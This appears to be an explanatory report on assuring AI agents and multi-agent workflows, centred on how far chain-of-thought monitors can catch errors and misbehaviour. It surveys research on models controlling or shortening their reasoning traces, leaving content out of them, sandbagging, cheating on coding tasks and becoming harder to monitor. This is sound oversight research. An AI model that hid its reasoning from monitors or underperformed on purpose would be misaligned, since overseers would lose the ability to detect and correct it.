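# Assuring the reasoning of AI agents, multi-agent workflows and evaluation pipelines

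## What is being checked, and what assurance means

Assuring an AI agent means finding out whether people have good grounds to rely on what it produces, and for which purposes. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the result and chooses again. Developers also combine agents into multi-agent workflows, where one might gather facts, another reason about them and a third write up the result. They then test the whole system with automated evaluations, which often use another language model as the grader. A mistake can enter at any of these points, and the finished text may look much the same with or without it.

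### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user types a request, ordinary software around the model, called the harness, adds it to the end of the prompt, a text that already contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a note on which folders the agent may change. The model processes the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message for the user.

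The model works from text that the harness gives it and never opens a file directly, so a harness that drops half a table or cuts off an error message can lead a good model to a bad conclusion. The harness has many parts that can go wrong, and OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) counts the instructions, tools, routing and output requirements among them.

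Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the same loop into three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

The history hₜ starts as the task description. The model carries out the rule π, which turns a history into an action aₜ. The environment E returns an observation oₜ, and ⊕ means "append". The last equation matters most for assurance because whatever the agent observes at step 3 is still in the history at step 50 and still affects the choice of action, whether or not the observation was true.

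A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Codex therefore uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter list of items once it passes a certain length. From then on the agent works from this digest, so a person who later reads the full log is reading something different from what the model was given.

Before an action, the model typically writes out some working. For example, it might write that it has found two revenue figures, that one looks restated, and that it will use the restated one. This text is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. Together with the messages, tool calls and results, it makes up the trajectory, the full record of one run. How useful a trace is for learning how an agent reached its answer depends on its faithfulness (how far it reflects what actually produced the answer) and on monitorability (how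 well an observer can detect a stated property of the model's behaviour from what the observer can see). The observer may not get the trace. Bolin shows that in Codex, the software on the user's machine receives a summary of the reasoning plus an encrypted block that it passes back to OpenAI's servers.

### How agents fit together

Suppose an investment firm sets up four agents to produce short reports on company results. The Researcher extracts figures from company filings. The Analyst computes how those figures changed from year to year. The Writer drafts a report from the Analyst's results. The Reviewer reads the draft and approves it without seeing the filings.

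Real systems come close to this. ModelScope, a platform for AI models, documents a financial research workflow in which a collector gathers statements and market data, an analyst works on them in a sandbox, and an aggregator assembles the final report. A recipe in *Deep Agents*, January Labs' documentation for an agent framework, includes a counterpart to the blind Reviewer. It gives the search results to the agent that writes a company analysis, but gives only the finished report to the agent that verifies it.

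The firm's workflow is a sequential chain, in which each agent works on the output of the one before. The point where one agent's output becomes another's input is a handoff. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, suggests placing programmatic checks, or gates, between the steps of such a chain. A gate between Researcher and Analyst might reject any figure that came without a page number. (Anthropic keeps the word "workflow" for systems whose path the developer fixed in code, and "agent" for those where the model directs its own process. Plenty of real systems mix the two, with agents that choose their own steps inside a sequence that somebody else laid down.)

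In other layouts, an orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, splits the task, assigns the parts to workers and collects the results. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a financial analysis with separate specialists for the wider economy, the company's fundamentals and quantitative signals. The orchestrator can decide how to divide the task after reading the request, so it might use five workers for one company and two for another. Its designer has to decide whether it is allowed to override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and what makes it stop. These choices can affect the accuracy of the result, because an orchestrator that isn't allowed to override a worker may have to pass on a figure it has identified as wrong.

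Peer agents work without an orchestrator. Each can message every other, and they debate over several rounds until they reach a consensus. Even four agents form six pairs, so a mistaken figure or a correction can travel through six channels. Kim and colleagues also describe a hybrid with an orchestrator and limited direct communication between workers.

Independent agents each attempt the task without communicating, and an aggregator merges their answers at the end. The merging method affects whether one agent's mistake reaches the final output. Voting usually removes a mistake that only one agent made. In the version that Kim and colleagues define, the aggregator joins the outputs together without comparing them, so the mistake remains.

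A single agent can consult its own history, at least until compaction. When several agents share the work, each can see the others' work only through messages or shared memory. The Analyst receives two numbers and a label from the Researcher, but not the footnote under the table, which might have explained that the company had restated last year's revenue.

### The evaluation pipeline is a chain too

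To find out whether a workflow like this one works, developers run it on tasks and grade the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the terms. A task is one test with defined inputs and criteria for success, such as working out from a set of filings how fast revenue grew. Each attempt is a trial. An evaluation harness gives the task to the system under test and records the trajectory. A grader marks the trajectory or the result, and the evaluation harness combines the marks into a score.

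The pipeline runs from task to harness to system under test to grader to score, and each stage relies on the output of the one before, just as the Writer relies on the Analyst. The system under test also has its own harness, called the agent harness. A score measures the model and agent harness together, so it may change when a developer changes only the agent harness.

Graders can be programs, people or language models. A program that looks for "15%" is fast and gives the same mark every time, but it may fail a report that contains "fifteen per cent" instead. An AI grader, also called an LLM judge, can handle varied wording but may give different marks to the same text. Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders, who are slow and expensive. The result also depends on what the grader checks. An agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, and a grader that reads the transcript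 will find that statement. To check whether the reservation exists, which Anthropic calls the outcome, the grader has to look in the airline's database.

The last step is to combine the marks into a score, and the result can depend heavily on how this is done. If an agent succeeds on 75% of trials and the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, while pass^3 suits a customer who needs the right answer every time.

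An end-to-end score also does little to show why performance dropped. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* points out that the model may have become overconfident on ambiguous prompts, skipped a check before submitting, or invented a command-line option.

### Right for the wrong reason, wrong for no fault of its own

Suppose a company's revenue rose 15%, from $400 million to $460 million, and its operating profit also rose 15%, from $80 million to $92 million.

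In one run, the Researcher extracts all four figures correctly, but the Analyst mistakenly uses the profit row, divides 12 by 80, and passes on "revenue growth: 15%". The report is still correct because revenue grew at the same rate as profit. A grader that compares the report with the answer key gives it full marks, but the same mistake will produce a false report on the next company whose profit and revenue grow at different rates.

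In another run, the Researcher reads the wrong column and gives the earlier revenue as $440 million. The Analyst subtracts, divides and gets 4.5%. Its reasoning is correct, but the report is wrong because the Researcher's figure was wrong. A better model in the Analyst's place could still get 4.5%.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the second run, the fault might be a defect in the tool that turns filings into text, which causes it to merge two columns that are close together. That fault is dormant on most filings and becomes active on this one. The error is the figure 440 in the Researcher's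 notes.

Whether an event counts as a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When the Researcher hands over 440, the Researcher has failed. For the Analyst, the same event is an external fault, meaning one that comes from outside, and it produces a new error, the 4.5%. The chain can repeat at each handoff. The workflow as a whole fails only if a report containing the error reaches somebody at the firm. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never get that far, because a later step overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

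The first run is harder to classify because the Analyst's state contained an error but the report came out right. Whether anything failed depends on what the firm had specified. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the older vocabulary to agents, splits a task specification into four parts: the outcome wanted, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent has authority to take, and a budget. If the firm asked only for the right number, nothing failed. If it also required every figure to come from the filing line cited for it, the run broke that condition. Wang and colleagues had to revise their scheme for annotating agent runs partly because it had no category for runs with a correct final answer and a failed process.

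They also note a problem with applying the older methods to agents. A conventional integrity check confirms that a stored item has not changed. The figure 440 would pass, since it travels from Researcher to Reviewer intact. The error lies in how the figure relates to a page that the later agents never see.

Sources differ in how they use "fault" and "failure". ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard on assurance vocabulary, uses "fault" for an item's inability to perform as required because of its internal state, and treats a failure as an event that results in a fault. This nearly reverses the order in Avižienis and colleagues, whose usage Wang and colleagues follow. Two engineers using different definitions can therefore agree about what happened in a run and still appear to contradict each other.

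### Confidence in what, exactly?

ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a defined property. It may also state how much uncertainty is tolerable, how long the claim holds and under what conditions. One example is that, for annual reports in English from US-listed companies, at least 99 in 100 growth figures in the workflow's approved reports match the filing to within 0.1 percentage points, as long as the models, prompts and tools stay the same. "The workflow is reliable" does not qualify because it sets no such limits. How strong a claim needs to be depends on how the reports are used. A firm that uses them to decide which companies to examine more closely can accept a weaker claim than one that sends them to clients.

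The UK government's guide *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) instead describes assurance as a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The two definitions are broadly compatible, since the process provides the grounds. But the standard's definition is usefully stricter, because it requires assurance to be about a particular claim.

Assurance requires an argument that connects evidence to a claim. This separates it from testing, monitoring and auditing, which people confuse with it. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and recording what it does. Monitoring means observing it in live use. Auditing means examining records and procedures against a set of requirements. All three produce evidence, and the standard lists test and audit results as examples. Writing the argument down in a structured form produces an assurance case.

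A perfect test result can support a weaker claim than it seems to. Suppose the firm checks 200 growth figures and finds every one correct. A workflow that gets 1 figure in 100 wrong would still pass that test about 13% of the time, if its errors are independent. The firm would have to check about 300 figures to bring that chance down to 5%. The calculation also assumes that the test filings resemble those the workflow will process later, and no number of test runs on the same filings can show that.

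The example claim above also holds only while the models, prompts and tools stay the same. Somebody has to keep checking that they have, so monitoring is part of the grounds for the claim for as long as the firm relies on it. ISO/IEC/IEEE exclude the assurance of a service in ongoing operation from the scope of their vocabulary, and that includes a workflow that runs every day on a model its supplier may update.

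Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence and propose measuring it by the extent to which one system has no means of tolerating another's failures. By that measure, the Reviewer trusts the Researcher almost completely, though possibly nobody at the firm decided that it should. The Reviewer's approval is some evidence that the report is readable and does not contradict itself. It is very little evidence of whether revenue grew by 15% or by 4.5%, however capable the model behind it.

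## What a written reasoning trace reveals

The investment firm could give its Reviewer the other agents' reasoning traces, or have a separate model read every trace and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Researchers call a program or model in that role a monitor. Whether a monitor would catch the Researcher's misread column depends on what the trace contains and how well the monitor can interpret it. People often treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

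There is good reason to expect traces to contain useful information. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can perform only a limited number of sequential computing steps for each token. When a calculation needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back while producing later tokens, so part of the calculation passes through text that a person can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring traces on this need to write down intermediate results, and adds a second reason. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, in which they reward the final answer and mostly don't reward or penalise the trace. A trace may therefore contain things that the training would penalise in an answer, including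 plans to misbehave.

### Faithful but hard to monitor, and the reverse

Suppose the Analyst writes "92 − 80 = 12, and 12 ÷ 80 = 15%", and this is exactly how the model arrived at 15%. The trace is faithful, but a monitor that has only the trace can't detect that the Analyst used the wrong row of the filing, where 80 is last year's profit, not last year's revenue. If the firm also gives the monitor the filing, it may be able to detect the error.

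*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reverse case, a trace that is not fully faithful but can still be monitored. An agent doing a long multiplication uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. The trace is incomplete and so, strictly speaking, not fully faithful, but any monitor that can also multiply 2 by 2 can follow the whole calculation. For this reason OpenAI, where Guan and colleagues work, aims for monitorability and cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability. Guan and colleagues consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure. Their position is sensible for catching misbehaviour, but it is less help to a firm that wants to show a client the trace as the explanation of a figure, because an explanation has to be faithful.

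*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a real example of a faithful trace that monitors couldn't use. The study used DeepSeek-14B, a model whose internals anyone can download and inspect, to analyse 200 pieces of code for security holes. The model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) contained a pattern that went with written statements identifying a hole. Neutralising that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for randomly chosen patterns. This is modest evidence that the model's written reasoning was connected with what produced its answer.

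They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, and asked whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was right 42% of the time, while answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. In one analysis that the jury accepted, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make one function underestimate the space that two others needed. All three functions stop at the same null character, so the overflow it described could not happen. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately with the original human labels (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's kappa with either person was about 0.15. The weak point was the AI jury rather than the traces, but somebody who saw only the jury's score might have blamed the traces and tried to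 make them longer.

### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to introduce something that changes the answer and then look for it in the trace. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. She keeps the questions where the model first answered correctly and then switched to the hinted option, and checks whether the traces from the hinted version mention the hint. A trace that doesn't mention it has left out something that probably changed the answer.

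Li and colleagues made three versions of each of 398 questions. In one an expert endorsed a wrong option, in another the user did, and the third gave no hint but moved a wrong option to first place. The expert's endorsement had the largest effect. Asked about a speech by Pope Urban II, DeepSeek-14B correctly chose an answer about pilgrimages, but switched to one about trade routes when the prompt added that a "Stanford professor" favoured it. It chose the expert's wrong option on 112 questions, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the hint.

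In a selected set of these cases, 73% of the traces referred to the expert. The rest gave no sign of an influence that was probably decisive. The 73% is itself hard to interpret, because a model can mention a professor's opinion without describing how it affected the answer. To check this, Li and colleagues copied activations from runs without the hint into runs with it, looking for the place in the model where the hint affected the answer. Seven such tests failed to find one. The influence may be spread across the whole model, or the method may be too weak.

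They also tested whether a monitor could identify which answers the hint had changed. It got 22 out of 22, but it also had the correct answers. A simple rule that compared the final answer with the correct one would have scored the same, so the result doesn't show that reading the trace helped. A firm considering a monitor should ask for its score without the trace.

### Cutting and altering the steps

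A perturbation test checks whether the steps written in the trace affect the answer, whereas a hint test looks for influences the trace leaves out. Suppose the Analyst has written "460 − 400 = 60, so growth is 60 ÷ 400", and the experimenter stops it there, changes 400 to 440 throughout, adjusts the subtraction to match and lets the model continue. If it answers 4.5%, the answer depended on the written numbers. If it still answers 15%, there are at least two explanations. The model may have had its answer before it wrote anything, or it may have gone back to the filing and corrected the change without saying so. Cutting the trace short is similarly ambiguous, because a model that gives the same answer from half the steps may have ignored the other half or may have done them without writing them down.

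*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches the tests to different ways a trace can be unfaithful. Hint tests can expose a justification that the model wrote for an answer it had already settled on. Perturbation tests are for traces where the model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the words don't reflect that computation. The remaining possibility is that the exact wording carries information a reader would miss, which researchers test by paraphrasing the trace and checking whether the model's accuracy falls. A good result on one test doesn't rule out the other kinds of unfaithfulness, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests.

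Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that traces were more faithful when the model was smaller or the task harder, as AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* recounts. This is probably because a model that can't do the task without writing has to use what it writes. So a firm that tests its Analyst on easy sums may learn little about the Analyst's traces on hard ones.

### OpenAI's three kinds of evaluation

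OpenAI measures monitorability directly by asking a monitor a question about the model's behaviour and checking the monitor's answer. Its December 2025 paper, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, sorts these evaluations into three kinds. An intervention evaluation changes something in the task, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's answer. In a process evaluation, the monitor has to work out how the model reached its answer, such as which method it used on a competition maths problem. In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to identify a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task with no honest solution.

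The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

Intervention evaluations need an extra step, because a model may pick the hinted option for its own reasons. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it. Suppose the model picks the hinted option in 6 runs without the hint and 24 runs with it. The estimated total effect is

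TE = p₁ − p₀ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

where p₁ and p₀ are the rates with and without the hint. About 6 of the 24 would probably have happened anyway, so a perfect monitor should attribute only about 18 of them to the hint, which is TE/p₁, or 75%.

This goes wrong when the hint does nothing, because the estimated effect will still be positive about half the time by chance. The monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues fixed this in April 2026 by splitting the runs. They use 18 runs from each group to decide whether the effect is large enough to count (more than 1.96 standard errors above zero) and the other 12 to calculate the score, so the random variation that lets a problem pass doesn't also affect its score.

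The fix showed that monitorability had only appeared to fall late in one training run. The evaluation tested for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and from about step 600 there was too little real sandbagging left to measure. Readers need to rule out this explanation before treating a falling monitorability score as a real decline.

### How much information is in the trace?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a mathematical account of when a trace can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, which depends on the prompt and the output. The mutual information I(Z;O|X) measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already has the prompt. It splits into two parts:

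I(Z;O|X) = I(Z;Y|X) + I(Z;O|X,Y)

The first part is information about the property, and only this part is useful to the monitor. The second part is information about everything else in the output.

Anwar and colleagues define the uplift δ as the accuracy of the best possible monitor with the prompt and trace, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor with the prompt alone. They prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Z;Y|X))

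Suppose the Analyst gets the growth figure wrong in one run out of five. A monitor that sees only the prompt does best by answering "right" every time, which gives 80% accuracy. If the trace always shows whether the figure will be wrong, accuracy rises to 100% and the uplift is 0.2. The trace's information about Y is then about 0.5 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so the formula allows an uplift of up to about 1, and the firm learns nothing new from it. The bound is more useful when the trace has no information about Y, because the uplift is then exactly zero.

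Suppose the traces reveal nothing about errors but always show whether the Analyst will present its result as a table or a sentence. If the two formats are equally likely, I(Z;O|X) is one bit, but the uplift is still zero. A link between trace and output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. The link doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a justification written after the fact or a trace that simply quotes the output can also predict it.

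Real monitors do worse than the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two sources. The information gap is the difference between the outputs the monitor predicts from the trace and those the agent tends to produce. The elicitation error is how badly the monitor would judge the property even if it knew the output. They expect the elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models. The security jury's results are consistent with this, since it had the final answers and still misjudged them.

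The uplift δ compares the trace with the prompt alone. A firm that already logs every output and tool call would want to know what the trace adds to those logs. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report how well monitors perform with actions only, with traces only and with both.

### How things changed during 2026

In 2025 the evidence was mostly encouraging. In its December evaluations, OpenAI found that monitors did much better with reasoning traces than with actions and outputs alone, and that longer traces were easier to monitor.

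OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, added to the optimism. It tested controllability, a model's ability to shape its own trace, by taking problems from existing benchmarks and adding an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. Across more than 13,000 such tasks, the share of traces that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% among the 13 models tested. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but control fell as models reasoned for longer, and in one small open model it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

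The researchers warned that they didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It has since risen. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking were 16.1% and 1.7%. The March range covers traces of all lengths, so the fairest comparison is among these three models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its trace.

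The same overview describes Astra as better aligned, meaning its behaviour is closer to what OpenAI intends. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's main evidence for good behaviour comes from monitoring the traces. If so, fewer flags could mean that Astra behaves better, that its traces are harder to read, or both. Evidence from actions doesn't have this problem, and the commentary notes that monitors that see only actions reportedly work better on Astra than on its predecessors.

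Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models but that its traces were still legible and informative. Once Google accounted for trace length, the model's controllability was no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Anthropic reported a slight increase in controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1 with the most effective prompt.

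The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave a more general assessment on December 2. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In one test, AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working, using the time a strong competition student would need as the measure of difficulty. Astra reached about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 for the best model tested before it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

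Both figures are estimates, and the larger one may be too high. When AISI assessed Astra in September, it warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. Even a much smaller jump would matter, because a reader of traces can miss any reasoning that a model can do without writing it down.

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

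### Why models need to write less

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, not to a change in architecture or to training that directly rewarded or penalised the traces. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too large to fit the earlier trend. It also notes that Astra's controllability rose during training, whereas OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning reduced controllability.

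OpenAI's follow-up in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), partly supports both sides. The researchers examined four possible influences on monitorability: pretraining (the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. They measured monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without a trace and how well it can control its trace. Better pretraining and some architectural changes increased what models could do without a trace, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

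The November result on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March study, but the two may be compatible. The tenfold fall in control in the March study came from one small model trained on maths, and the November claim is only that control *can* increase. A developer still can't assume that more of this training will keep traces hard to control.

The pretraining result may be the hardest to address. Developers judge pretraining by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can later do more without written reasoning. If this holds, the loss of monitorability comes from the same improvement that developers are trying to achieve.

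The loudest public argument has been about architecture. An ordinary model passes text through a fixed stack of layers once for each new token. A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, sends its internal results through some of the same layers several times before it produces the token, so it can do more computation in sequence without writing anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covers the claim that part of Astra works this way and safety experts' fear that people will lose the ability to monitor how agents reason.

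Looping can hide reasoning from the written trace, but it is unclear how much it does so in Astra. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the looped design. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats the design as established but says that Astra uses only a little looping. According to Sify's summary, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka considers the link between looping and hidden reasoning much weaker than some headlines suggest. To settle the question, someone outside OpenAI would need to compare versions of the model with and without the loops.

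Some evidence suggests that training can also make traces more informative about the output. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards traces for this. The reward in the earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues shows how this can work. The model writes 16 traces for the same prompt, and the program compares the probability of an output given its own trace with the average probability of that output across all 16. If those are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is based on log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4, while a trace that would fit any answer equally well gets no reward.

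Bakker and Anwar tried their version on three models whose traces researchers had deliberately made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. But the method rewards information about the output as a whole, so the reward could in principle rise while the information about a particular property stays the same. Nobody has yet shown that the method would reverse the decline in a model like Astra.

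### When a task requires written reasoning

The best reason to keep reading traces is that some tasks are still too long for a model to complete without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning within ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. AISI likewise considers monitoring useful where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

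This is only partly reassuring because, mathematically, a trace that is necessary for a task must contain information about the output, but not necessarily about the property the monitor is looking for. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Most of this research is about misbehaviour, but the investment firm is mainly worried about mistakes. Controllability matters less for mistakes, because an Analyst that picks the wrong row has no reason to conceal it. Models' growing ability to work without writing down the steps matters more. An older model might have written "12 ÷ 80", which a monitor with the filing could check, whereas a newer one may go straight from the filing to "15%" and leave no working to check. The firm can still require the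 Analyst to include its inputs and formula in the output. This is a condition on the step, so it doesn't depend on the trace.

### What a deployer actually receives

Monitorability scores usually describe what a developer can do with raw traces, which the firm may never get. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation that appears in a user interface. Information can disappear at each step. If the Researcher's raw trace reads "two columns here, probably the right-hand one, though the header is unclear", a summary might read "extracted prior-year revenue from the filing", omitting the doubt, which was the most useful part for a monitor.

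*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared what the main vendors provided as of September. Anthropic let the caller choose between the raw trace, a summary, and a signature with no readable reasoning. OpenAI returned only summaries from its reasoning models, citing safety. Google displayed the full trace in its web console, but a program that called the model got only a signed block that lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning. An automated workflow calls models through a program, so a firm's monitor would have no reasoning to read from a Google model, even though an employee could read the trace in the console. These arrangements can change, so a firm should check the current documentation for the exact model it uses. A firm that downloads and runs a model itself can keep the raw trace.

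Vendors have reasons to withhold traces. Competitors could train their own models on them, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that developers give raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies. They don't ask developers to make the traces public. Several developers have already given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to raw traces from their internal models for a pilot risk assessment.

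The vendor may also do the monitoring itself. OpenAI says it monitors all external use of Astra in which the model calls tools. That could catch an agent that tries to disable a safeguard, but it is unlikely to catch a figure from the wrong column, because OpenAI's monitors look for misaligned behaviour, not mistakes in the firm's arithmetic. The firm also shouldn't use OpenAI's published scores as evidence about its own monitor, which checks for different problems and reads only summaries.

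### One decision, several logs

Even a firm with every raw trace from a multi-agent system would have trouble finding the whole reasoning behind a report, because no single log contains it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that planning and deliberation in these systems are spread over several agents' contexts and the handoffs between them.

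In the run where the Researcher read last year's revenue as $440 million, the Researcher's trace might record a choice between two columns. The Analyst's trace begins with 440 and 460 and contains a correct division. The Writer's trace is about wording, and the Reviewer's is about whether the report is clear and consistent. All four traces could be faithful, and a monitor that read them one at a time might pass them all. Someone could find the mistake only by comparing the filing with the Researcher's choice and then following the number 440 through the later steps. If the agents run on models from different vendors, the trace for one of those steps may be available only as a summary, and the trace for another may not be available at all.

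To make reconstruction easier, Reid and colleagues recommend that every handoff include a readable record of the task's sender, recipient, objective and accompanying context. They also suggest a graph of how information flowed between the agents, and tools for searching and summarising the logs. These measures let a reviewer find the right trace among hundreds, which may be most of the reviewer's work in a long workflow, but they can't recover reasoning that an agent never wrote down.

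They propose a direct test of whether the records are good enough. The organisation picks some completed runs and asks its reviewers to work out what happened, which evidence the agents used and where somebody could have intervened. It then measures how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they took, how many handoffs the reviewers missed and how confident the reviewers were. The investment firm could start with the run that produced 4.5%, and see whether any reviewer traces the figure to the misread column.

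## How errors pass from stage to stage

In the run that ended at 4.5%, the Researcher's misread figure passed through three handoffs, and no agent stopped it. Later agents sometimes correct or drop such a mistake, and sometimes draw several wrong conclusions from it. Studies have started to measure how often each outcome occurs, and the results depend heavily on what the later agents can see and how the study defines an error.

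### The arithmetic of long runs

The simplest model assumes that every step has the same chance p of being right, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting through t steps is then pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

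For s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 steps when p is 0.999. Although people often treat this compounding as bad news for long tasks, Sinha and colleagues stress that it also lets an improvement of less than one percentage point per step make the run ten times longer. That improvement would barely show up on a benchmark of short tasks.

If a firm needs 99 reports in 100 to be right (s = 0.99), the formula allows only about 10 steps, even at a step accuracy of 0.999. The result also depends on what counts as a step, so anyone who quotes a step accuracy has to specify which steps it covers. If each of the firm's four agents is right 99% of the time, the workflow succeeds 96% of the time. If the agents make 200 tool calls between them and each call is right 99% of the time, it succeeds about 13% of the time.

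Both main assumptions are doubtful for real agents. An agent that finds and fixes its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose accuracy drops during the run will do worse.

### When an agent reads its own mistakes

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues used a task that is very easy to do once. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. It needs no plan or outside knowledge. Five of the seven open models they tested were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

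A turn counted as correct if the model updated its total correctly, even when the total it started from was wrong. An earlier mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns wrong, but accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on. The decline may have been because the text had grown longer or because it now contained the model's own mistakes.

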